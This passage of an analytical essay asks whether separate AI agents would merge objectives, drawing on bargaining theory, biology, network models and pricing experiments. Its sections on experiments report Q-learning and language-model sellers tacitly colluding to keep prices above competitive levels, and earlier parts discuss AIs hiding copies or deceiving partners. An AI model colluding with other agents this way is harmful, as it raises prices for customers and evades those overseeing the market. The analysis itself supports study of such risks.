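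Thornley also accepted that a far-sighted designer or a training process could give short-sighted agents complete preferences because this improved their results. The pressure towards a single objective would then come from outside the agents. If the process selected the agents for their joint results, it would be selecting on the whole system, and the agents would not need to negotiate.

### What could prevent a deal

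Most economists deny that real markets behave like one utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell challenge this view by arguing that, if it is right, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. One could equally take the absence of those contracts as evidence that goals do not merge easily. Traders are capable planners with strong incentives and access to courts, yet they have not used contracts to reach a common objective.

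Disagreement over terms is one likely reason that systems would fail to merge. Suppose that, in the merged shop example, each program would score 4 if it stayed separate. Both would gain from a merger that followed the pricing program's favourite plan with any probability between 25% and 75%. All of these mergers are Pareto-optimal, and the programs have opposite preferences among them. Each also has a reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them. If it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place. AIs might do better by revealing their utility functions to each other, but each would have to be sure that the function it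 saw was the real one.

Enforcing the agreement may be even harder. In the coin-flip example, the loser gets nothing but would have a 40% chance if it fought, so it will fight unless something prevents it. The winner's chance then falls from 100% to 40%. This leaves each AI with a 40% chance before the flip, the same as without an agreement. Dai proposes that the parties hand over their assets first, so the loser has nothing to fight with. This works only if neither has kept a secret reserve or a hidden copy of itself, which is easy to make because the AIs are software.

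Whether systems can verify each other's goals depends on how they work. Two programs with short, readable code could inspect each other. A neural network stores its goals, if it has any, in millions or billions of numbers, and reading the numbers does not reveal the goals. More capable systems might be better both at interpreting one another and at hiding things. Dai's and Yudkowsky's arguments both depend on the ability to interpret improving faster than the ability to hide, and neither argument shows that it would.

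A neural network may also have no separate utility function to merge. Defenders of merging reply that two networks could each score a proposed outcome, and a successor could learn to maximise the weighted total. But the scores would need a common scale. If the pricing program multiplied all its scores by ten, it would behave the same on its own, but its scores would dominate a simple sum. Choosing the scale is therefore the same bargaining problem as choosing the weights. AIs without explicit utility functions might also negotiate a successor whose values they both find acceptable, much as people draft a constitution. Harsanyi's formula might then describe the result only loosely.

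Even parties that could write a complete agreement may prefer not to. In *More is Less*, Hart and Halonen-Akatwijuka (2024) observe that contracts often leave out events that both sides could foresee and describe. They explain that covering an event leaves less to argue about if it happens, but the agreed terms can become a reference point that makes negotiation harder if something else happens instead. This explanation is about human parties and may not apply to software, but it is a reason not to assume that rational parties will sign every contract available to them.

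Finally, trade may achieve most of what a merger would. In the shop's original game, the programs can get stuck at one of the two peaks, although each would score one point more at the other. They can reach the better peak just by agreeing to move together one morning. Neither would then gain by moving back, so the agreement needs no enforcement, and neither program's objective has to change.

If trading used up no resources, the parties would realise every available mutual gain. If they also had the same beliefs, the result would maximise some weighted sum of their goals, just as a merged system would. An observer could still distinguish trading from merging by giving one party more to trade with. If the pricing program received a larger budget, a trading pair would shift towards that program's goal because it would have more to offer, whereas a merged pair with fixed weights would spend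 the extra money on the same weighted sum as before. Dai's case for merging therefore depends on trade using up resources, and is weaker wherever AIs can trade without using many.

### Which premises a narrow optimiser could meet

Dai and Yudkowsky wrote about systems that understand their own goals, model other agents and control resources. The shop's pricing program does none of these things, but an agent that runs on a language model may do some of them, even if its maker scores it on one narrow task.

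| Requirement for a merger | Pricing program that learns by trial and error | Language-model agent with a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| An objective that others can combine with theirs | Yes, if its score is a formula | Uncertain, because its instructions may not match what it learned in training |
| Ability to foresee what a new objective would lead to | No | Possibly |
| A way to make and accept offers | No, it can only set prices | Yes, if it can exchange messages |
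| Ability to verify the other party's objective | No | Weak, because it can read the other's messages but learn little from its weights |
| Power to change its own objective or build a successor | No, its maker controls the score | Usually no, though it may be able to write instructions for other agents |
| Resources to hand over | No, they belong to the shop's owner | Only what its user lets it control |

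The simple program comes closest to having an explicit objective, the requirement that critics of merging question most often, but it fails the other requirements. Better planning would help with foresight and offers, but it wouldn't by itself give a program control over its score or its resources.

A language-model agent could agree in writing to pursue a common goal. It might keep to the agreement while the text remained in its context, but its weights would stay the same. If it went back to its original task in a new setting without the text, the agreement would be a form of coordination rather than a merged objective.

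Continued training makes a lasting merger less likely. If the pricing program's maker keeps rewarding it for margin alone, training will tend to remove any agreement that lowers its margin. Agreements that raise both programs' scores can survive, but the programs could keep those without merging.

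## Evidence from biology and from models of self-organising networks

Living things have repeatedly combined into larger organisms whose parts now work almost entirely for the whole, although genes and cells can't foresee the effects of a merger or bargain over its terms. Evolutionary biologists have studied how this happened without a planner. A separate line of research uses simulated networks, in which units that each act only to raise their own score can come to raise one another's scores too.

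### How separate replicators became one organism

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described events in which things that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Self-copying genes joined into chromosomes. One microbe took in another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Biologists now call these events transitions in individuality.

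A gene or a cell is an optimiser only in a loose sense, because natural selection does the searching. The measure that a gene or cell appears to increase is the number of its copies. Each part can raise that number by itself before a transition, but afterwards its success depends on that of the whole.

*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses the biologist David Queller's distinction between *fraternal* transitions, in which related parts join together, as cells did to form bodies, and *egalitarian* ones, in which the parts are unrelated, like the two microbes that combined to form cells with mitochondria. Copies of one AI model resemble the cells of a body, but programs from different makers are more like the two microbes, so egalitarian transitions are the better comparison for separately built systems.

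### What keeps the parts together

Almost every animal starts life as a single fertilised egg, so its cells begin as genetic copies. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but it helps eggs or sperm that carry the same genes. *Multicellularity in animals* compares this single-cell stage to strict monogamy in insects. Colonies with sterile workers evolved only where queens mated with one male for life. A worker is then as closely related to her siblings, on average, as she would be to her own offspring (a relatedness of 0.5), so she loses nothing genetically by raising siblings. If a termite queen mated equally with two males, the average relatedness between siblings would fall to 0.375, and a worker would have to raise four siblings to make up for three offspring of her own.

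The genes in a genome are not copies of one another, and fair inheritance is a major reason they are selected for the same outcome. In meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, each of the two versions of a gene normally has a 50% chance of entering a given egg or sperm. Neither version can gain at the other's expense, so each spreads mainly by helping the body have more offspring.

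Enforcement, like relatedness, can help align individuals with their group. In many wasps and bees, workers police one another by eating other workers' eggs. *The evolution of competition and policing* describes policing as an alternative to relatedness, and cites wasp data in which policing was most common in the groups with the lowest relatedness.

Parts that can't reproduce alone also have less to gain from conflict. Mitochondria have lost most of their original genes, many of them to the cell's nucleus, and cannot live outside a cell. *Scaffolding individuality* (Griesemer and Shavit, 2023) defines a transition as joining a new reproducing collective while losing the capacity to reproduce independently.

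None of these conditions requires a part to acquire a new objective. Each part still tends to do whatever left more copies of its genes in the past, but it has lost most ways of spreading its genes at the whole's expense. Coerced help can even become voluntary without a new objective. In the model from *Eusociality through conflict dissolution*, mothers first manipulate some of their offspring into helping them. Mothers then evolve to specialise in reproduction, which makes the help more valuable, until helping serves the helpers' own genetic interests.

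An organism has an objective in effect, because "survive and reproduce" predicts how it responds to cold, hunger or injury. Its parts are weaker evidence for a merged objective. Transplanting a kidney is a similar test to moving the stocking program to another shop. The kidney keeps its narrow task, filtering the recipient's blood as it filtered the donor's, and no longer contributes to the donor's reproduction.

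### When the parts break away

Some genes pass to more than the usual half of a carrier's offspring. The Segregation Distorter genes of fruit flies, for example, do this by destroying sperm that carry the rival version. In a stable population, each parent has two offspring on average, and an ordinary version of a gene passes from a carrier to one of them. Suppose a distorting gene reaches 90% of a carrier's offspring but does so much harm that carriers average only 1.2 offspring. It still reaches 1.08 offspring per carrier, compared with one for the ordinary version, so it spreads while rare even though it harms every carrier.

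Mitochondria and the nucleus can also come into conflict, because their genes are inherited differently. Plants usually inherit their mitochondria from the seed parent, not through pollen. In some species, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which doesn't reduce their own chances of being passed on. Pollen does carry nuclear genes, and some of these have evolved to restore pollen production.

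Cancer is a similar failure among the cells of a body. A line of cells that escapes the normal limits on division multiplies for a time and then usually dies with the body. A few lines, such as the facial cancer that Tasmanian devils pass to one another by biting, have outlived the animal in which they arose.

These failures occur in organisms whose ancestors completed their transitions hundreds of millions of years ago, so unification needs constant maintenance even after natural selection has had that long to improve it. If a group of programs began to act as one, we would have no reason to assume it would continue without similar maintenance.

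Shared genes may not be the most important part of that maintenance. The biologist Michael Levin regards a body as a collective of cells that pool their goals. A single cell keeps its own chemistry within limits, but cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals can together pursue a much larger goal, such as growing a limb to the right shape and then stopping. On this account, a cell that loses contact with its neighbours returns to its own small-scale goals, which can lead to cancer.

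Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) give evidence for this view in *Design for an Individual*. Experimenters have induced cancerous growth by disrupting the electrical signals between cells, and in some cases reversed it by restoring the signals, without changing any genes. Planarian flatworms provide a natural test. They can reproduce by splitting in two, without a single-cell stage, and their cells become genetically diverse over generations. Yet they keep their form and behaviour and rarely get cancer.

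Levin's account seems to apply to software more easily than explanations based on relatedness, because programs can exchange signals but have no genes. However, a long history of selection on whole bodies shaped how cells respond to these signals. The experiments show that signals can maintain a common goal among cells with that history, but they are much weaker evidence that signals could create one among parts without it.

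### Selection on the whole

Once bodies reproduce as units, selection can favour those whose parts work best together, without anyone choosing the goal. This requires that bodies differ, that they pass on their differences, and that some leave more descendants because of those differences. Selection between bodies cannot explain how bodies first formed, because it can only act once they exist.

Selection also continues among the parts, sometimes in opposition to selection on the whole. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* tested this with evolving organisms that competed both within and between groups. Within a group, an individual gained most by doing one highly rewarded task, but tournaments between groups favoured those whose members did a variety of tasks between them. Groups still evolved a division of labour, with some members doing poorly rewarded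 work, at various intervals between tournaments. Even a little migration between groups substantially reduced this division of labour.

A similar conflict could arise in the shop. Suppose a new version of the stocking program orders more generously, which lowers its own score by 1 point but raises the pricing program's by 3. A maker that judges the program by its own score would drop this version. An owner who judges the pair by its total would keep it, because the total rises by 2. If a version's survival depends on the pair's total with weight k and on its own score with weight 1 − k, the generous version survives when

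2k − (1 − k) > 0,

which means that k must be more than one third.

In software, the equivalent of migration is replacing one program at a time. It can separate partners, and habits that depend on a particular partner survive only if the pair stays together. In the shop's original game, the two matched combinations of price and stock scored 9 and 7 in total, and each mismatch scored 4. Suppose a chain of shops uses programs with fixed habits, and half its branches have the pair that scores 9 while the rest have the pair that scores 7, for an average of 8. If the chain copies its best pair into every branch, the average rises to 9. If it instead reassigns the programs at random, the four combinations become equally common and the average falls to 6.

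Some business practices do select whole groups, as when the owner renews the pair of programs that earns the most, or a firm tunes a chain of AI agents on the quality of its final output. In both cases someone has chosen the goal. Competition between shops is closer to natural selection, because a shop whose two programs work badly together may lose customers and may close, although nobody set out to test the pair.

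But when a shop closes, its programs stay in use because their makers still sell them elsewhere. The makers also keep training each program on its own score, and may update it thousands of times in the year a chain takes to compare its branches. Selection on individual programs is therefore likely to be much faster than selection on whole shops.

| Condition | Example in nature | Programs from different makers |
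|---|---|---|
| Common descent | Cells that grow from one egg | Absent, or partial if both makers adapted the same base model |
| Fair inheritance | Equal chances for both versions of a gene | Absent, because the owner can renew one program and drop the other |
| Policing | Workers that eat other workers' eggs | Possible, if the owner or another program penalises behaviour that harms the group |
| No separate reproduction | Mitochondria that can't live outside a cell | Absent while each maker can sell its program alone |

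Copies of one model meet more of these conditions, because their maker usually keeps or replaces them all together. If the maker judges them by their combined results, selection acts on them much as it acts on the cells of a body.

*Molecular patterns and processes in evolving sociality* describes the biologist Andrew Bourke's three stages in the evolution of a superorganism, such as an ant colony. A group forms, it persists, and then its members become unable to live alone. The shop's programs have completed the first stage, and their group persists only because the owner keeps paying for both.

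### A network of selfish units

Selection can act on a whole only once that whole exists, but a group might improve before then. *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) showed one way this could happen. The units in its model are selfish in that each acts only to raise its own score.

Each unit i has a state sᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. The link ωᵢⱼ measures how much unit i gains by matching unit j, and is negative if i gains by differing from j. The unit's score is

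uᵢ = Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ.

The units take turns, and each picks the state that gives it the higher score. Watson, Buckley and Mills, in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, an earlier report, describe the same kind of network by its *energy*:

E = −Σᵢⱼ ωᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ.

The energy is the negative of the sum of all the units' scores, so it is low when the units satisfy one another well. If the links are symmetric (ωᵢⱼ = ωⱼᵢ), the network is a potential game, so each selfish move lowers the energy and the units settle.

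The programs may settle on a poor combination of choices. Suppose the shop has a pricing program and a stocking program for bread, and another pair for fish. Each program chooses Friday or Saturday for its weekly promotion. A program earns 1 point for matching the other program at its own counter and 0.2 points for matching each program at the other counter. Each mismatch loses it as many points as a match would have earned.

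| Promotion days | Each program's score | Total | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both counters on the same day | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 | 5.6 | −5.6 |
| Bread on one day, fish on the other | 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 2.4 | −2.4 |

All four programs would be better off with a common day. But if the counters have settled on different days, a program that switches alone falls from 0.6 to −0.6, so none switches. From a random start, the programs are equally likely to end up in either arrangement.

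Watson and colleagues also let the units adjust their links. If unit i raises its link to unit j by a small amount r, its score changes by r sᵢ sⱼ. This is a gain if the two units are in the same state and a loss if they are in different states. A selfish unit therefore raises its links to units that currently match it and lowers its links to those that don't. *Hebb's rule*, a simple model of learning in the brain, makes the same change:

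Δωᵢⱼ = δ sᵢ sⱼ,

where δ is the learning rate. People often summarise it as "neurons that fire together wire together". Nobody has to build this rule into the units, because it follows from their self-interest.

On its own, this adjustment only entrenches whichever arrangement the units reach first. The network improves when something repeatedly disturbs it. Suppose a public holiday occasionally scrambles the four programs' choices, after which they settle again and adjust their links. The links within each counter stay at 1, the highest value the model allows. The links between counters start at 0.2 and change slightly each time, rising when the counters settle on the same day and falling when they settle on different days.

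If the links between counters rise above 0.5, matching the two programs at the other counter is worth more than matching the one at the same counter. Choosing different days is then no longer stable, and the programs always settle on a common day. If the links fall below −0.5, the common day is no longer stable. Until the links pass one of these limits, both arrangements are equally likely, so the links drift at random. They start 0.3 below the upper limit and 0.7 above the lower one, so if the steps are very small, they reach the upper limit first 70% of the time. The network then finds the better arrangement after every disturbance, up from half the time originally. If the steps were so large that the first result pushed the links past a limit, the chance of ending up with the better arrangement would be 50%.

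The four programs improve only because their original links give the better arrangement a head start. Larger networks have two further advantages. Better arrangements tend to be reached from more starting points, so the network visits and reinforces them more often. The network can also combine features that recur in many mediocre arrangements into a better one that it has never visited.

### What the simulations found

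Watson and colleagues tested two kinds of network. The first had 120 units, each with about eight random links of strength 1 or −1. Such a network contains conflicts that no arrangement can fully resolve. For example, if A gains by matching B, and B by matching C, but A and C gain by differing, at least one link is always unsatisfied.

The second network had 100 units in 20 groups of five, with link strengths of 1 within groups and 0.01 between them. In the two best arrangements, all 100 units are in the same state. But each group can settle into either state, so there are about a million stable arrangements.

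In both cases, Watson and colleagues repeatedly set every unit to a random state, let the network settle and then let the units adjust their links slightly. They always measured the result using the original links, so the network could not appear to improve just because its units had made their scores easier to raise.

| Network | Measure | Original links | Adjusted links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | Share of runs that ended in a best arrangement | 0.08% | 95.8%, after 150 resets |
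| Grouped | Average number of resets before first finding a best arrangement | 1,010 | 76 |
| Random | Quality of outcomes | 99.56% of outcomes were worse than the most common one with adjusted links | Measured after 500 resets |

The fall from 1,010 resets to 76 is the most important result, because a network that only remembered the best arrangement it had already found could not have reached the best one overall for the first time any sooner.

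Watson, Buckley and Mills's earlier report shows how this can happen. They arranged units in a ring, with stronger links between close neighbours. At first the ring settled into small patches, each with its own state. Neighbours shared a state more often than distant units did, so the adjustments strengthened the short links. The patches grew, so that more distant units also shared a state, and eventually one patch covered the whole ring. In another run, with twice the learning rate, the ring became stuck with two patches.

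### What the improvement depends on

The improvement requires slow adjustment and disturbances that lead the network to many different stable arrangements. It would not happen in a single two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interest leads to only one stable outcome, a poor one, and selfish changes to the links would reinforce it. The improvement also depends on the strength of the links between groups. When Watson, Buckley and Mills made these links very weak, the adjusting network was almost as slow as the original one, and when they made them as strong as the links within groups, there were no poor arrangements to escape.

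If the links are not symmetric, the arrangement with the highest total may not be stable, and selfish adjustments can't reinforce an arrangement the units never settle into. Watson and colleagues conjecture that the average result would still improve, but they did not test this.

They point out that, in any given arrangement, a selfish adjustment changes both directions of a link by the same amount, so two units whose links start with opposite signs will come to have links with the same sign. This weakens the earlier objection that makers who choose scores separately will almost never make them symmetric, but only if the programs can change how much they gain from one another. The shop's makers set the scores, and the programs can't change them.

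The final network might also fail the causal test for an objective. Suppose customers' habits change, so that bread and fish sell better on different days and the original link between counters goes from 0.2 to −0.2. If the learned part of the link has already grown large, the four programs will keep choosing a common day, and each repetition will strengthen that part further. An observer who saw only the programs' first solution might think that they jointly maximised their total score, but that objective would predict the wrong choice after the change.

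### Habits in place of new scores

A program that can't change how it is scored may still form habits. Davies, Watson and colleagues (2011), in *If you can't be with the one you love*, simulated agents that gradually came to prefer whatever relationship they currently had with each neighbour, whether matching it or differing from it. With repeated disturbances, the network eventually had only one stable arrangement left, which was very likely to give the highest or nearly the highest total score.

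These agents acted on a distorted view of their scores. Watson and colleagues explain that habit sometimes led an agent to a choice that lowered its true score, but the group then reached arrangements in which the average true score was higher. For commercial programs, this is the most plausible version of the mechanism, because a learning program could easily come to rely on its partner's usual behaviour. It is also the easiest to disrupt. As with agreements that lower a program's score, continued training would tend to remove a habit that does so, even if the habit would have helped the group later.

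The same process does not need agents. *Individual and Global Adaptation in Networks*, by Watson, Mills and colleagues, describes particles joined by springs that slowly deform under stress, and this system also forms a memory of past patterns. The paper discusses agents that form coalitions, so that several can switch together and escape an arrangement that none could leave alone. In the shop, the two fish programs could form a coalition and move to the bread counter's day together.

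In work closer to engineering, Watson, Buckley and Mills (2011) applied the method to problems equivalent to dividing tasks among separate workers (*Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems*). Watson, Levin and Buckley describe a simulated ecosystem by Daniel Power in which competition between species represented the rules of a Sudoku puzzle. As the species evolved, each under selection for its own success, the ecosystem often came to settle on solutions to puzzles that people find very difficult.

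In these cases the modellers chose the problem by setting the original links. The simulations therefore show that selfish units can learn to solve a problem together without a central controller, but not that the links between separately built programs would define a problem worth solving.

### From a better network to a new individual

An ecosystem that solves a Sudoku puzzle is not an organism, because its species still reproduce separately. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) sets out a general theory of evolution as a form of learning in networks. Watson, Levin and Buckley later used this theory to propose how selection on the parts could produce a new whole.

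They start from cases in which the best behaviour for one part depends on what another part does. In the shop's original game, for example, neither price is better in itself, so judging the pricing program alone is a poor guide to how well the pair will do. In a body, some cells must become eggs or sperm and others must not, and a cell's best role depends on the others.

A body needs different kinds of cells, but if they reproduced at different rates, selection among them would destroy the mixture. Watson, Levin and Buckley identify two ways to prevent this. Cells with the same genes can take on different roles in response to their neighbours, as they do in animals, or parts with different genes can reproduce together, as chromosomes do.

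They propose that a new individual forms when interactions among the parts meet three requirements:

- The parts respond to one another, so that each can adopt a role that suits the others.
- The interactions have some depth, with some parts taking on roles first and then directing others, as the layers of a neural network pass on results.
- The joint result controls which parts reproduce, or when.

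They predict that such interactions will evolve under the same conditions that let a deep neural network learn, including varied experience and a pressure towards simplicity.

No model yet demonstrates the whole process, as they acknowledge. Some of their models improve a network through selection on its parts, but don't produce deep enough interactions. Others evolve deep interactions, but only by selecting whole systems. A third group creates new reproducing units, but assumes that partners can join directly, without the signals and responses through which a body develops. The proposal that connects these results is still a hypothesis.

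Supporters of kin selection can argue that the cells of a body were never really separate individuals, since they share the same genes. Watson, Levin and Buckley answer that this doesn't explain how unrelated microbes became one cell, or how the single-cell stage evolved. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether selection acts at one level or another. That would make it harder to say when a transition has happened. In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto challenges the assumption that something must be an individual before selection can act on it. If he is right, selection could favour good pairs of programs long before any pair resembled an organism.

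In another account, *ecological scaffolding*, the environment groups the parts first. Microbes that live in mats around separate reed stems, for example, already form groups that can spread or die out. Selection can then favour microbes that help keep their group together, and eventually the group no longer needs the reeds. Watson, Levin and Buckley object that this depends on a fortunate environment, and that the parts might instead evolve to disperse.

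The first objection is weaker for software, because businesses already group programs. A shop holds its two programs together much as a reed stem holds a mat of microbes. The second objection still applies, because each maker has a commercial reason to keep its program easy to sell to other shops. If the grouping began to sustain itself, the two programs would work less and less well with other programs, and replacing just one would cost the owner more and more.

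## Experiments with groups of learning agents

In the simulated networks, each unit chose between two states and the modellers set the links. Researchers have also experimented on programs that are closer to commercial ones and that set prices, choose names or guess numbers. Pricing experiments have the advantage that economists can calculate what sellers would earn in full competition and as a single firm, and can then place each result on a scale between the two.

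### The profit-gain index

Suppose several sellers each set a price every period, and each tries to raise its own profit. Let πᴺ be a seller's profit in the competitive case, the Nash equilibrium of a single period. Let πᴹ be its profit when a monopolist that owned all the sellers chose every price. If the sellers actually earn π̄ on average, the *profit-gain index* is

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ).

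It is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market with four sellers that each pay 1 for an item. Each earns 0.0815 a period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.2011 at the monopoly price of 2.05. If they average 0.17, they gain 0.0885 of the 0.1196 between those two profits, so the index is about 0.74. The index is negative if sellers earn less than the competitive profit, either because they charge less than the competitive price or because they charge so much that customers stop buying. If all four charge 3.00, each earns about 0.034 and the index is about −0.40.

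The best-known result comes from a market of the same kind with two sellers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave each seller a *Q-learning* program, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of every action in every situation and corrects one entry after each move. Here the situation was the two prices from the previous period. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. The index reached about 0.85.

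Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both prices gradually rose again. They interpreted this as punishment, which economists treat as the mark of real collusion because it makes cheating unprofitable. Without such evidence, high prices might only show that the programs had learned badly. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted their output more than far-sighted ones did, although the threat of punishment could not have influenced them.

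Punishment is evidence of coordination, but it is also evidence against a common objective. Demand in this market depends only on current prices. If one owner controlled both sellers and someone forced a price cut on the first, the owner would gain nothing by cutting the second one's price in the next period. The hypothesis that the pair maximises joint profit therefore predicts the usual prices fairly well but not the response to a forced cut, so the pair fails the causal test for that objective.

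### Do the programs really punish?

Two papers from October 2026 repeated the forced price cut and came to different conclusions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market and then switched learning off. As in the original experiment, the rival usually lowered its price after a forced cut. It did so in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs later returned to their earlier prices or cycle of prices. But when the researchers forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival also lowered its price, in 960 pairs. Punishing a price rise is an odd way to protect high prices, although a rule could in principle punish every departure from the usual price.

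The return to high prices has a simpler explanation. Each program chooses among 15 prices, so there are 225 combinations of last period's prices. Once learning stops, each combination leads to exactly one next combination, so the sequence must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same repeating pattern, so prices in those pairs would return to it after any disturbance. Even pairs of programs with random tables returned in about 70% of trials, though they took nearly three times as long.

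Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best plan each program could have followed against its partner's fixed rule. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect, but the best plan raised long-run profit by 17.5% on average. The programs had not found these plans because they seldom tried the necessary moves before exploration ended.

Finally, they paired programs from different training runs, which resembles moving the stocking program to another shop. A price index, on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had tried a similar swap while the programs were still learning, and saw the profit gain drop from 85% to about 20% before the new partners partly recovered it. The high prices depended on which programs were paired. Programs with a merged objective might also coordinate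 badly with an unfamiliar partner, but nothing here suggests that either program brought a common objective to its new pairing.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, concluded that Q-learners in the pricing game do punish price cuts. They copied a running market, forced a price cut in only one copy, and gave both copies the same random draws, so any later difference would be due to the cut. A seller that cared only about current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit a rival cut. The Q-learners lowered theirs by 1.30, and the cut lost money.

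The two papers differ mainly over what to call enforcement. Both find that a one-period price cut is unprofitable. Tran and Yu count any response that makes it unprofitable as enforcement, whatever rule produces the response, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also ask whether the response would deter the most profitable deviation.

Poor learning better explains the results in Tran and Yu's other market, where two traders with private information decide how heavily to trade an asset. They would earn more together if both held back. Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to the joint optimum, yet neither reacted when the other traded more, and either could have profited by doing so. Random noise had made some large orders look bad early on, and the programs had stopped trying them. Programs that considered only the current period traded even less than the joint optimum.

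These results also depend on the learning method. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners that explore enough show no collusion. But in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning firms can lock in high prices forever without communicating, and a regulator who looked for punishment could miss this. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

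Learning methods other than Q-learning often compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard ones in a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. UCB, which gives extra credit to options it has tried less often, kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 had reached the competitive region after ten million periods. PPO was among the methods that moved towards competitive prices, although *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) had found that PPO sellers could charge more than the competitive price in a different simulated market.

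Sellers with a joint objective would not always charge high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers that learn both what to charge and how much to bid for advertising. Two sellers that maximised their joint profit would bid as little as possible, and under some conditions they would then charge less than competing sellers, so customers might prefer them.

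### Sellers that run on language models

A shop cannot wait hundreds of thousands of periods for its pricing program to learn, but a language model can follow a written instruction from the start and adapt within a few dozen. Lee describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-4 sellers, told to maximise long-run profit, quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Small changes to the wording of the instruction affected how far prices rose above that level.

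Those sellers were copies of one model. Lee's experiment is closer to the question of separately built systems, because it mixed models from four developers: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and a model from DeepSeek. Lee used each developer's cheapest version, with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. Every seller received the same instruction to maximise its long-run profit, a table of the last 20 periods, and two short notes it had written to itself. It did not know the demand formula. Lee tested 11 mixtures of four sellers, ran each mixture 20 times for 200 periods, and measured the last 50 periods. Eight of the mixtures were:

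| Sellers in the market | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

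Mixing developers made no reliable difference on average. The index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across markets of copies, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Which models were in the market mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods or so and rarely changed them after that, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher price. GPT sellers never stopped changing their prices, and two of them were enough to keep most markets from settling.

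The four sellers from two developers may have reached an index of 0.92 because these models start with high prices and then stop adjusting them, and some mixtures happen to stop near the monopoly price. The all-Gemini markets make this seem more likely than that the four were acting as one firm. In four of those runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half of its competitive profit. A single owner would have cut all four prices, but the sellers described the result in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave.

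The sellers also shared the gains unequally. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini settled at an average price of 1.85 and DeepSeek at 1.79, which shifted about a quarter of the possible monopoly gain from Gemini to DeepSeek. The Gemini sellers mostly let this continue. After period 30, they cut their own prices in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

Lee used one prompt and small models, and larger models may behave differently. On Lee's main test, none of the seven differences between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the difference for the market with one seller of each kind is significant on a second test. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues of pairs drawn from GPT, Grok and Gemini models, in which mixed pairs also colluded about as much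 as pairs of copies.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that other differences between sellers had larger effects. Their experiment used open models based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead each seller should count its profits, which past prices it could see, and what kind of program it was.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
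|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner with a fixed policy | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that kept learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

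Sellers with different time horizons, and therefore different objectives, coordinated less well. A gap in ability did not reduce coordination, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Separately built programs are likely to differ in objective, data and method, so the figure for two patient copies is probably a poor guide to how well they would coordinate.

The same model can behave differently depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model sellers kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set one price each period using a full record that included their rivals' prices. Sellers moved towards the competitive price when they instead received occasional summaries of their own profits and gave a probability for each possible price. When one seller of each kind competed, the one with the full record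 could set a high price and the other would learn to charge slightly less.

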